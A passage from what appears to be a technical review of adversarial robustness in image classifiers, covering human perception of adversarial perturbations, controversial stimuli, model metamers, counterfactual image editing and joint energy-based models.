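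Whether 30 is small depends on what we compare it with. It is less than a quarter of the distance between two photographs, and people can still recognize a photograph with random noise of that size. But an even smaller edit can replace the main object in a photograph, which naturally changes what people see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22.

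I think 30 is therefore a small distance in pixel space but a generous allowance for an edit. Surprisingly, a classifier can find a suitable change automatically, starting from an arbitrary photograph. The targeted effect first passed 10 points at a budget of 9, which is arguably more impressive because that budget is 6 grey levels per value and less than half the distance of the pineapple edit.

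Both budgets are noticeable by the standard of the bird survey, where most people detected perturbations of 4 levels and over 80% detected 8. A change that looks like fur may be easier to overlook than grain of the same size. But Gaziv and colleagues' participants only had to name an animal, so we don't know how many realized someone had altered the picture.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no simple distance measure can separate harmless edits from meaningful ones. An ideal measure would always place a picture closer to every picture of the same category than to any picture of a different one. Anyone with such a measure could always label a new picture correctly by copying the label of the closest labelled picture, so building the measure is at least as hard as building a perfect classifier.

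With an imperfect measure such as L2, any training budget has a drawback. Too small a budget leaves the classifier sensitive to changes that mean nothing to people, while too large a budget trains it to ignore changes that people do care about. The second error produces what Tramèr and colleagues call invariance-based adversarial examples, which are images whose category has changed for people but not for the classifier.

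They made such examples from the handwritten digits in MNIST, where networks could already withstand large perturbations. For each digit, they searched the dataset for the closest picture of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to construct the edit. They also made some edits by hand. An edit counted as successful if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit.

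| Edit | Edits that changed the digit for people |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels, by any amount | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports a similar experiment with 40 people, using a looser criterion that required only the most common answer to change.

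One of the networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested was mathematically proven to keep the original label for 87% of the test digits under any perturbation up to 0.4. On the edited digits, the network's labels matched people's only 60% of the time for the automatic edits and 12% for the handmade ones. People still saw the original digit in 63% of the automatic edits and 12% of the handmade ones, so the network seems to have kept its original answer almost every time. The proof was valid, but it only covered the original labels, which were no longer right for many of the edited digits.

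An L-infinity budget of 0.4 lets each pixel change by up to 102 grey levels, which is large and easy to notice. It is standard for MNIST only because the digits are almost entirely black and white. People can see a grey stroke of 0.4, but a network that treats everything below half brightness as black can ignore it.

Tramèr and colleagues expected the same conflict on photographs once networks became robust to larger perturbations. The conflict is probably still rare in networks trained to resist perturbations up to 3, because Tramèr and colleagues' pineapple edit was far larger. Training a classifier to resist every perturbation up to 30 would be a mistake, because perturbations within that limit changed the answers of Gaziv and colleagues' participants.

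### What standard classifiers can do

Gaziv and colleagues found that edits from a standard network had no targeted effect on people. Two other studies did find an effect, using more sensitive tests and groups of standard networks.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) optimized each perturbation against ten networks at once. They reasoned that a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another classifier, including a person. They also added a layer in front of each network that blurs the picture away from its centre, roughly as the eye does, so that the perturbation couldn't rely on peripheral detail that people don't see.

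The 38 participants saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that interrupt visual processing. They then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. Elsayed and colleagues used perturbations with an L-infinity size of 32 grey levels, intending them to be noticeable but too small to change which category someone with unlimited time would choose.

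Participants made more errors with these pictures than with the originals. Any strong perturbation might cause errors by degrading the picture, so Elsayed and colleagues added the same perturbations upside down as a control. This keeps the amount and general texture of the noise but breaks its connection with the picture. Participants were more accurate with the flipped perturbations than with the upright ones.

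In a second control, both available answers were wrong, so damage to the picture couldn't favour either. For example, participants choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with a slightly larger budget of 40. People still chose the targeted category significantly more than half the time.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with brief viewing, people's error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with adversarial perturbations than with flipped ones. This is probably the same data, because the participant numbers match in all three category pairs and several researchers worked on both studies, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication.

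They also point out that a change of 32 levels may be enough to hide important parts of the object. When they repeated the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, people still made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures, compared with 8.9% of the flipped controls, so hiding may explain some of the original effect.

A perturbation with an L-infinity size of 32 can have a root-mean-square change of up to 32 grey levels, yet it added only a few percentage points of error in a two-choice task where people saw the image very briefly. Gaziv and colleagues' edits, made with a robust guide, redirected most answers with a root-mean-square change of 20. The tasks and categories differed, but the difference in effect is so large that the guide's training is the most plausible reason.

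Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels. They showed people two edited versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Because both versions contain the same original object, that object gives people no reason to prefer either one, and even a very faint influence from the edits can show up over many trials.

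They ran three versions of this test, with almost 400 participants in each:

- Both pictures showed a cat, one edited to look more like a cat to the networks and the other less.
- The pictures showed something else, one edited towards "cat" and the other with the same perturbation mirrored left to right.
- One picture was edited towards "cat" and the other towards, say, "truck", and the question alternated between the two.

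In all three versions, people's choices matched the networks' slightly more often than chance, by about 3 to 7 percentage points averaged over the budgets. The third version is the most convincing because it alternated between two questions. Someone who just picked the more distorted picture would give the same answer to both, but these participants tended to change their answer with the question.

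At 2 grey levels in the third version, people agreed with the networks on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A neural network that played no part in making the perturbations agreed on 85.3%. The budget of 2 is small in norm and, judging by the bird survey, hard to notice. It also doesn't change the category people see, since even at 16 levels they made relatively few errors when they had to name a single edited picture.

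These results support the earlier suspicion that a standard network's noisy-looking gradient contains some features of the target category. People can faintly detect them when the task controls for everything else in the picture. This is consistent with Gaziv and colleagues' null result, since a bias of two percentage points in choosing between almost identical pictures would hardly affect which of nine animals someone names.

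The type of network also mattered. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the picture, with a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of the picture directly. Both were about 86% accurate on ImageNet. When people saw one edit from each, they more often chose the self-attention network's edit as closer to the target category. Its perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with that difference. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that robust networks' gradients also follow edges. Edges may therefore help make a perturbation meaningful to people, though neither study tested this directly.

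### Edits that make the right answer clearer

A gradient can also strengthen the category a picture already belongs to. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used a robust ResNet-50 to raise the logit of the correct category in animal photographs, then tested whether people recognized the animals more easily. The 62 participants saw each photograph for only 17 milliseconds and chose from 16 animals. Their accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% on those edited with an L2 budget of 20. Most of the gain came from photographs the network had rated as difficult, and it seemed to level off as the budget grew.

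Three ordinary methods of improving contrast and lighting, including Adobe Lightroom's automatic setting, had no significant effect. They changed the pictures more than the classifier did, with average L2 sizes of 26, 43 and 106. This again suggests that the direction of an edit matters more than its size.

Talbot and colleagues then asked whether such edits could help people learn unfamiliar categories. Beginners practised telling apart four species of moth, or four kinds of skin lesion, with feedback after each answer. The edit budget was 8 in the first block of 16 pictures, half as much in each block after that, and zero in the last two of the eight blocks. The final test used only unedited pictures.

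| Training pictures | Moths, final accuracy | Skin lesions, final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited, in random order | 47% | 38% |
| Edited, with the edits fading out | 58% | 45% |
| The same edited pictures, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Edited, and starting with easy pictures | 60% | 47% |

Guessing gives 25% in both tasks. The fading edits helped even without selecting easy pictures, and the small extra gain from combining the two was not statistically significant. The benefit carried over to unedited pictures, which is stronger evidence of meaningful features than a correct answer about an edited picture. In one species of moth, for example, the edit enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings.

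These budgets were small. On a 224 × 224 picture, a budget of 8 corresponds to about 5 grey levels per value, and by the fourth block the edits had fallen to less than 1. People looking for changes might have noticed the first edits but probably not the later ones. Talbot and colleagues didn't test different strengths systematically, so we don't know how much the faintest edits contributed.

With large edit budgets, harmless moles all tended to turn into smooth, uniform blobs. That makes them easy to distinguish from melanomas, which are often irregular, but it hides how varied harmless moles are. Most of the skin pictures in the dataset show pale skin, so an edit that strengthens "melanoma" may teach people what melanoma looks like only on pale skin.

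## Do robust classifiers and people draw the same category boundaries?

In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, edits made with a robust classifier led people to choose the intended animal about 60% of the time. The classifier and the viewers therefore agree on some of the edited pictures, but they may still draw different boundaries between categories. A boundary is the set of pictures where the answer switches from one category to the other, and every edit could succeed even if the classifier's boundary were very different from the viewers'.

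Suppose pictures vary in only two ways, a and b. People see a cat whenever a is positive, while a classifier outputs "cat" whenever a + b is positive. The classifier's gradient points equally along a and b, so an edit of length 1 along it raises a by about 0.71, and a long enough edit makes people see a cat from any starting picture. But the two boundaries cross at 45 degrees. If pictures are spread evenly in all directions around the crossing point, the classifier's label differs from people's for a quarter of them. Finding those pictures requires searching for disagreement directly.

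### Pictures that split two classifiers

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) proposed searching for controversial stimuli, which are pictures that get clearly different answers from two models. If model A detects a 7 and model B detects a 3, at least one of them must disagree with people, whatever people see. Unlike an adversarial attack, this method doesn't assume a right answer, because researchers can make the picture first and ask people afterwards.

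For the digits 7 and 3, the search maximizes

c(x) = min( p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) )

The score is the smallest of the four terms, so it is high only if A detects a 7 but not a 3 and B detects a 3 but not a 7. The models in this experiment rated each digit separately, so one model could detect both. Golan and colleagues started from random static, followed the gradient of a smoothed version of this score, and kept pictures that scored at least 0.75.

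"Controversial stimuli: Pitting neural networks against each other as models of human cognition" compared nine models of handwritten digit recognition. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 100 ordinary pictures and 720 controversial ones, which were made so that two models would classify them differently. The pictures made with two standard networks looked meaningless. When one of the two was a network adversarially trained with an L2 budget, traces of digits appeared, and people's answers tended to match that network's. It still predicted people's ratings less well than three models that classify a digit by comparing it with a model of the digits or by reconstructing it. A network trained against L-infinity perturbations did significantly worse than these four.

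On CIFAR-10 pictures, with seven models and 60 people, the model that best predicted people's ratings was a hybrid network trained both to classify pictures and to estimate how probable they are. Two adversarially trained networks came next, and on the controversial pictures alone they did not differ significantly from the hybrid. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

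### Robust ImageNet classifiers against 60 people

When two robust models are compared, a search in pixel space often produces pictures that people can't recognize. Such pictures are a weak test of category boundaries, because the classifiers weren't trained to reject pictures that contain no object. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) therefore searched the inputs of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of numbers into a picture. The GAN was trained on ImageNet photographs, so its pictures contained object-like forms even when they looked odd.

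For each picture, they gave two classifiers different targets, such as "lion" for A and "race car" for B, and minimized

−log p_A(lion) − log p_B(race car)

The search adjusted the 128 numbers in the generator's random input and two more that controlled the mixture of the target categories. An evolutionary algorithm ran for up to 500 rounds, drawing 22 candidates in each round and moving its sampling towards the better ones. It used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect the search.

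The four classifiers were two convolutional networks and two transformers, all adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Their robust accuracy ranged from 42% to 62%. The four classifiers form six pairs, and the eight categories form 56 ordered pairs of targets. Reznik and colleagues ran at least eight searches for each combination of classifier pair and target pair and kept the three most controversial pictures, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008.

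Each of the 60 participants judged 168 pictures, choosing between the two target categories without a time limit and reporting their confidence. Ten people judged each picture.

| Predictor of a participant's choice | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Each of the four classifiers, on pictures optimized against it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same classifiers, on pictures optimized against the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
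| 17 other robust classifiers, on all pictures | 67.3% on average |
| Another participant | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the nine other participants | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The last row uses the same sets of pictures as the first, so ambiguous pictures can't explain the gap between the two rows. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the four classifiers agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. Agreement was also near 50% when participants said they were certain. On a score from −1 to 1 that takes confidence into account, the two convolutional networks had a weak positive match with people (0.10 and 0.15), and the transformers had no significant match.

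The experiment's design partly fixes the figures near 50%. Participants chose between two options, each matching one of the two competing classifiers, so every answer agreed with exactly one classifier and the average over all four had to be 50%. An individual classifier could still have done well. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who followed one classifier's preferences, with a realistic amount of disagreement, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The other three would have averaged about 38%. In the real experiment no classifier stood out, so the search found many confident disagreements with people for every one of them.

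The 17 other classifiers come from the RobustBench leaderboard and were not used to make the pictures. Their agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, which is better than guessing but below the agreement between people. There was no significant correlation between a classifier's robust accuracy and its agreement with people. A sample of 17 could easily miss a moderate correlation, so this is only weak evidence that more robustness wouldn't help.

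### What selection does to the numbers

Suppose the toy example had a second classifier, which answers "cat" whenever a − b is positive. Each classifier agrees with people on 75% of all pictures. The two classifiers disagree on half of all pictures, and within that half each agrees with people only 50% of the time. A search for controversial pictures draws only from the disputed half. The test is fair, because a classifier with the same boundary as people would still agree with them on all of these pictures, but it tests the worst case. The 50% therefore doesn't estimate how often a robust classifier and a person would disagree about an ordinary photograph. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the four classifiers gave the correct label 71% to 80% of the time, choosing from a thousand categories instead of two.

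The comparison with the 17 other classifiers avoids the most direct form of selection, but some remains because Reznik and colleagues chose pictures that robust classifiers disagreed about, and the 17 are robust classifiers trained on the same dataset. These classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, no more often than they agreed with people. Reznik and colleagues did not select for disagreement among people. The gap of 14 percentage points between 67.3% and 81.3% may therefore be smaller on pictures chosen without regard to whether classifiers or people disagree about them.

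People can also look inconsistent when someone selects pictures to make them look that way. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated digits that lay on a classifier's boundary or that two classifiers labelled differently, and collected 116,715 judgments from 246 people. For nearly 80% of the pictures, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits, though often almost all of those answers were the same digit. They then trained copies of a network on individual participants' answers, and used pairs of these copies to generate digits to try to get two particular people to disagree. This worked significantly better than a random baseline.

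The same experiment compares boundaries more directly. Before training on human answers, one network's uncertainty about a digit had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with how much people disagreed about it. After training, the correlation was 0.74. The network could represent boundaries close to people's, but it had not learned them from ordinary labelled digits.

### The pictures a network confidently assigns to a category

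Salvatore and colleagues examined whole categories instead of pairs of models. For each category, they sampled from the set of all pictures that a network assigns to it with a probability above 90%. They started from random static, followed the gradient of the category's log-probability, and stopped as soon as the probability passed 90%. They repeated this with new static to collect up to a million pictures.

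They measured how varied the samples were with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally along three directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is 3. Variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is along one direction. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gives a lower bound on the dimension when the dimension is high.

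The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, but only about 10 for real pictures of a single category (20 by the second measure). On ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard network and about 20 for photographs. For CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, the sets for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters were equally large.

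Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the sets of samples became less varied as robust accuracy rose. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio, which measures this variety, still averaged about 250, roughly 25 times the figure for real pictures.

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | What the samples look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | about 3,060 | static |
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | nothing recognizable |
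| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | a recognizable dog and horse |
| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | a recognizable horse, dog and deer |

The last two rows list only the categories with recognizable samples. Most other samples from these networks still looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues also compared the main directions in which samples and real pictures vary, and found them hardly more similar than they would be by chance, even for the most robust networks. Samples from robust ImageNet networks began to show textures and parts of objects.

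A network with a more varied set is also easier to fool, according to Salvatore and colleagues, because the set passes close to every picture. In their simplified model, a flat set with d dimensions can't match a random picture in the remaining D − d directions. The squared difference between two random values between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so these directions add (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. With D = 3,072, that is about 509 for a 20-dimensional set and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. In the real networks, too, the search had to travel farther from static when the participation ratio was lower.

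This is weaker evidence for a link between robustness and dimension than it seems, because the sampling method itself connects the two. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops almost where it began, so the samples are nearly the original static, which varies in all 3,072 directions. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks. Standard networks often assign real pictures at least 95% confidence, whereas robust ones typically assign 60% to 70% even when they are right, so the search has to push robust networks well past their usual confidence.

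"Dimension" is also a loose term here. A picture just inside the set can change slightly in any direction without leaving it, so strictly speaking the set has all 3,072 dimensions for every network. The participation ratio measures how evenly the search's endpoints spread out. None of this affects the basic finding that a standard network confidently labels as cats pictures next to almost any static, and that even very robust networks do the same with many pictures in which people see nothing recognizable.

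### Changes that a network ignores

Guided edits rely on changes that affect a classifier's output, but comparing boundaries also requires knowing which changes leave that output the same. In the toy example, a picture can move from a = 1, b = 0 to a = −1, b = 2 without changing the classifier's sum, although people stop seeing a cat along the way.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with pictures they call model metamers. They started from static and adjusted it until the activity at one stage of a network matched the activity a photograph produces there. The later stages and the final label then match too. If the network discards only information that people also ignore, people should see the photographed object in the metamer.

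People recognized metamers from the early stages of standard networks, but for metamers from the last stages they were close to chance in choosing among 16 categories. Adversarial training made the late-stage metamers significantly more recognizable in all five vision networks tested, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. The metamers were still not fully recognizable, even though having only 16 options made the task easier.

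Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognizable metamers (a correlation of 0.31). Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training helps, but that robustness doesn't drive the improvement. They also showed each network's metamers to other networks, which mostly failed to recognize those generated from the late layers of standard networks. People largely recognized the same metamers that other networks did. Much of what a network wrongly ignores is therefore specific to that network, which fits Reznik and colleagues' finding that each classifier did worst on the pictures optimized against it.

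Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, changed CIFAR-10 pictures by at least a given L2 size while keeping the network's answer correct. At a size of 16, or about 74 grey levels per value, a standard network still classified every picture correctly, while five people named the object correctly on 8% of trials. An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy also kept its answer under large changes. We can learn little from this about its boundaries, because Borji didn't show people the pictures made with this network. If those pictures still showed the original object, the network was right to keep its answer.

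### Why guided edits can still work

Adversarial training controls a classifier's predictions only within a small distance of the training pictures. Golan and colleagues and Reznik and colleagues both point out that the training objective does not directly specify where the boundaries should go beyond that distance. Off-manifold robustness is also local. A robust classifier can therefore have a useful gradient at a photograph and a misplaced boundary farther away.

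The two kinds of experiment also select different pictures. Gaziv and colleagues' edits usually changed a second robust network's answer before they changed people's answers, so their successful edits are mostly pictures that robust networks classify the same way. The search for controversial pictures excludes these. A classifier can therefore do well in the first kind of experiment and no better than chance in the second without contradiction.

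Distance from photographs can't be the whole explanation, because Gaziv and colleagues' edits also worked when they started from static, whereas most of Salvatore and colleagues' samples looked like noise. Gaziv and colleagues used larger pictures, ran the edits for many more steps, and made people pick one of nine animals. They also used guides trained against L2 perturbations, while Salvatore and colleagues' 18 networks and all of Reznik and colleagues' classifiers came from L-infinity benchmarks. L-infinity training produced worse guides in Gaziv and colleagues' own comparison, and the L2-trained network did better on Golan and colleagues' digits. L2-trained ImageNet classifiers may well match people's boundaries more closely, but nobody has run the GAN experiment with them.

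Training a classifier to model what pictures look like, as well as to label them, may help more, since such models did best in Golan and colleagues' experiments. Reznik and colleagues also suggest this, but no one has tested it on ImageNet pictures like theirs. For now, the confidence of the robust classifier guiding an edit is poor evidence that the edit has worked. A second classifier that wasn't used for the edit is a better check, but the 17 classifiers that weren't used to make Reznik and colleagues' pictures still disagreed with people about a third of the time.

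## How well does editing by a classifier alone work on photographs?

Editing guided only by a classifier sometimes produces images that look like photographs, but nothing in the procedure requires it to. Most of the evidence that it can do so is example pictures, in some cases backed by a score from another network. How convincing the results are depends heavily on the kind of picture the edit starts from.

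### Digits and thumbnails

An MNIST digit is a white stroke in the middle of a black square. The background never varies, so an edit doesn't have to fit in with it, and a new stroke doesn't need plausible lighting or texture. There are only nine other digits to aim for, and many digits differ by one or two short strokes. Closing the two gaps on the left of a 3 gives an 8, and if each gap covers about 10 pixels, the change has an L2 size of about √20 ≈ 4.5. Tramèr and colleagues could make most of these changes by hand within an L-infinity budget of 0.4.

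Success on digits is therefore weak evidence of success on photographs. Yet most papers in a review of counterfactual explanations, cited in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), had tested only on tabular data or MNIST. A visual counterfactual is a realistic, minimally changed version of a picture that the classifier assigns to a different, chosen category.

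CIFAR-10 adds colour and real backgrounds, but a typical picture shows one object that fills much of the frame, and there are still only ten categories. Boreiko and colleagues edited cars towards "truck" and frogs towards "cat" with an L2 budget of 2.5, about 12 grey levels per value. Every network they compared assigned the edited pictures to the target class with high confidence, but only the adversarially robust networks produced visible features of that class.

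Boreiko and colleagues scored the edits with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A standard network called Inception computes features of the edited pictures and of real ones, and the FID measures how much the averages and correlations of those features differ between the two sets. A lower score is better. Edits that changed nothing would score very well, because the pictures would still be real photographs. The researchers therefore also edited pictures from outside the dataset into its categories, and averaged the two scores.

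A non-robust network scored 69.7 (lower is better). The network with the highest robust accuracy under L2 attacks scored 34.9, while a slightly less robust one scored 19.1. The network that scored 19.1 had also been adversarially trained on pictures from outside the ten categories, which may have made it less confident about pictures with no recognizable object. A classifier's robust accuracy is thus only a rough guide to how well it edits.

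### One robust classifier for many tasks

Santurkar and colleagues applied the method to 224 × 224 photographs, using an ordinary ResNet-50 with L2 adversarial training and almost no tuning. They showed randomly selected results, which is fairer than picking the best ones.

| Task | Starting picture | L2 budget | How they judged it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation, CIFAR-10 | random blur | 30 | Inception Score |
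| Generation, ImageNet | random blur | 40 | Inception Score and FID |
| Translation, such as horse to zebra | photograph | 60 | by eye |
| Inpainting | photograph with a 60 × 60 patch blanked out | 21 | by eye |
| Super-resolution, CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 picture enlarged to 224 × 224 | 15 | by eye |
| Super-resolution, Restricted ImageNet | 28 × 28 picture enlarged to 224 × 224 | 8 | average pixel error |
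| Sketch to photograph | hand drawing | not reported | by eye |

Like Kaur and colleagues, they generated images by starting from random pictures that matched a class only in their pixel averages and correlations. A full table of correlations for 224 × 224 photographs would have about 23 billion entries, so they first shrank the photographs fourfold in each direction, which reduces the table to about 89 million. The starting picture is blurry but already has the typical colours and layout of its class, so the final image doesn't come from the classifier's gradient alone.

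The Inception Score is high when the Inception network classifies each picture confidently and the set covers many categories. BigGAN and WGAN-GP are generative adversarial networks, and BigGAN was the best available at the time.

| Inception Score | Real pictures | BigGAN | WGAN-GP | Robust classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 9.22 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | 331.9 | 233.1 | 11.6 | 259.0 |

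On ImageNet the classifier beat BigGAN on Inception Score, but its FID was far worse, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their samples are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. Inception Score rewards one network's confidence, so it is a poor test of images made by raising another network's confidence. FID is probably closer to a viewer's judgment.

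Translation worked best between categories that differ in colour or texture. The edits added stripes to turn horses into zebras and changed the colour of apples to turn them into oranges. Santurkar and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each pair of categories, such as summer and winter landscapes, but a classifier trained on all of ImageNet could also make the horse and apple edits.

The inpainting experiment filled a square patch with the photograph's average colour, then raised the classifier's score for the correct category while penalizing changes outside the patch. The limit of 21 on the total change lets each colour value there shift by about 51 grey levels if nothing outside the patch changes. Many repairs looked close to the original. Some failures were plausible but different from the original, and others were obviously wrong.

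Super-resolution is the only one of these tasks in which the results were compared directly with the correct images. On Restricted ImageNet, the robust classifier had a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of average error, of 21.53, compared with 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard way of enlarging pictures. These correspond to typical errors of about 21.4 and 22.0 grey levels, so the gain is tiny. The edited pictures looked sharper around the animals, but some were blocky because the edit began from a crude enlargement.

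The sketches came from a graduate student with no art training. The classifier's edits added fur and other detail while keeping the student's outline.

### Keeping the change on the object

Budgets of 40 or 60 are large enough to repaint much of a photograph, but a counterfactual should change only what separates one category from another. Boreiko and colleagues found that L2 edits altered the background even with a budget of 12. On 2,048 photographs with the object's outline marked, only 57% of the L2 change fell on the object.

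An L1 budget had the opposite problem. It concentrated the change in so few pixels that some took on extreme, unnatural colours. As a compromise, Boreiko and colleagues used the L1.5 norm:

‖δ‖₁.₅ = (|δ₁|^1.5 + |δ₂|^1.5 + … + |δ_d|^1.5)^(1/1.5)

If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the best step under a norm with exponent p moves each value in proportion to its gradient entry raised to the power 1/(p − 1). The power is 1 for L2 and 2 for L1.5. If one gradient entry is three times another, its pixel value moves three times as far as the other's under L2 and nine times as far under L1.5, so a faint gradient in the background has much less effect under L1.5.

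Projection onto an L1.5 budget is slow, so they replaced projected gradient descent with the Frank–Wolfe method. Each round finds the allowed picture s that would raise the target's log-probability most if the current gradient held everywhere, and moves the edited picture x part of the way there:

x ← (1 − γ)x + γs

Here γ is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the program adjusts as it runs. A weighted average of two allowed pictures is also allowed, so the method needs no projection.

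An L1.5 budget of 50 allows a change of about 4.5 grey levels at every value of a 224 × 224 photograph, or 21 levels at a tenth of the values. The L2 budget of 12 allows 8 levels at every value, or 25 at a tenth of them. The two budgets allow similar changes to a small object, but the L1.5 budget allows little more than half as much change across the whole picture.

In the user study, 18 machine-learning researchers looked at edits of 94 photographs under all three norms and ticked the descriptions that applied. The classifier guiding the edits was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained in the L2 norm, then briefly trained against attacks in other norms.

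| Norm | Budget | Realistic | Adds meaningful features | Subtle but understandable | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 400 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% | 22.6 |
| L1.5 | 50 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% | 14.8 |
| L2 | 12 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% | 15.5 |

L1.5 edits did better than L2 edits on realism (p = 0.02) and subtlety, with no significant difference in meaningful features. The realism result is somewhat uncertain because the test treats the answers as independent, although the same 18 people gave all of them. Participants called even the L1.5 edits realistic less than 40% of the time on average.

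The choice of target also matters. The best-rated example turned a hummingbird into a brambling, another bird. The worst was an attempt to turn a paddle into a bearskin hat, which no edit within these budgets could achieve. Boreiko and colleagues mostly chose targets that the classifier already rated as likely or that belonged to a related group, so their results provide little evidence about distant categories.

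They also provide better evidence on which norm to train with. With L1.5 edits, the FID was 29.8 for a non-robust ResNet-50, 23.8 for an L-infinity-trained one and 16.4 for an L2-trained one. This agrees with the earlier, weaker evidence for L2 training. However, one extra epoch of training against several norms lowered the L-infinity network's FID to 15.1.

Some of the edits failed in informative ways. When the target was "granny smith", a kind of apple, text-like marks kept appearing. Boreiko and colleagues checked the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that category and found watermarks on 90, including 53 from the same stock-photo company. Adding that watermark to test photographs made several classifiers, including non-robust ones, misclassify them as "granny smith" more often. Edits towards "white shark" tended to add a grid instead of a shark, because many training photographs show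 the bars of a diver's cage. These failures are useful for debugging a classifier, but no choice of norm will fix them for someone who wants a picture of a shark.

### One network that classifies, resists attacks and generates

A robust classifier can produce recognizable pictures although nobody trained it to model what pictures look like. Several groups have tried to add that training. They build on the joint energy-based model (JEM), which Grathwohl and colleagues proposed in 2019. It treats each logit as the logarithm of the joint probability of picture and category, up to a constant:

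p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z

Z is the same for every picture. Summing over the categories gives the probability of the picture itself, and the energy is

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

so probable pictures have low energy. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives back the softmax formula, and the classifier's answers stay the same.

This reading gives a meaning to the logit shift described earlier. In a JEM, the shift changes how probable the picture is, and training has to fit it to real data. As in Srinivas and Fleuret's reading, raising a logit moves the picture towards more probable examples of that category. To draw samples, one follows the gradient and adds a little noise at each step:

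x ← x + (c²/2) ∇ₓ log p(x) + c · noise

This is close to the editing loop. Training lowers the energy of real pictures and raises the energy of the samples.

*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) used the energy-based interpretation to study why robust classifiers can generate images, and proposed JEAT, a method that combines adversarial and energy-based training. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) also combined the two, and reported a better Inception Score and FID on CIFAR-10 than either a robust classifier or a joint energy-based model (JEM) alone.

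Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, measured how much an attack raises a picture's energy. The average difference was 10.18 for a standard network, 5.93 for a JEM and 1.46 for an adversarially trained network. But JEMs gave real and generated pictures more similar energies than adversarially trained networks did. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a network to give similar energies to real, generated and attacked pictures. During training, a search finds perturbed pictures with high energy, and the training step lowers that energy towards the original picture's. The results are for CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured using AutoAttack.

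| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original JEM | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.40 |
| Best image quality among the JEMs compared | 96.03% | 29.63% | 17.38 |
| JEAT | 85.16% | 28.43% | 38.24 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 |

The new network is far more robust than the other hybrids, though one of them generates better pictures. Jiang and colleagues ran AutoAttack without adapting it to their method, so the network's robust accuracy still needs testing with attacks designed for it.

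The image scores also depend heavily on where sampling starts. Another robust classifier in the comparison had an FID of 177.92 with the starting pictures used for the other models, but a better FID of 30.74 when it started from pictures built from the main directions of variation in the data. This dependence is also a reason to be careful with Santurkar and colleagues' class-specific blurs.

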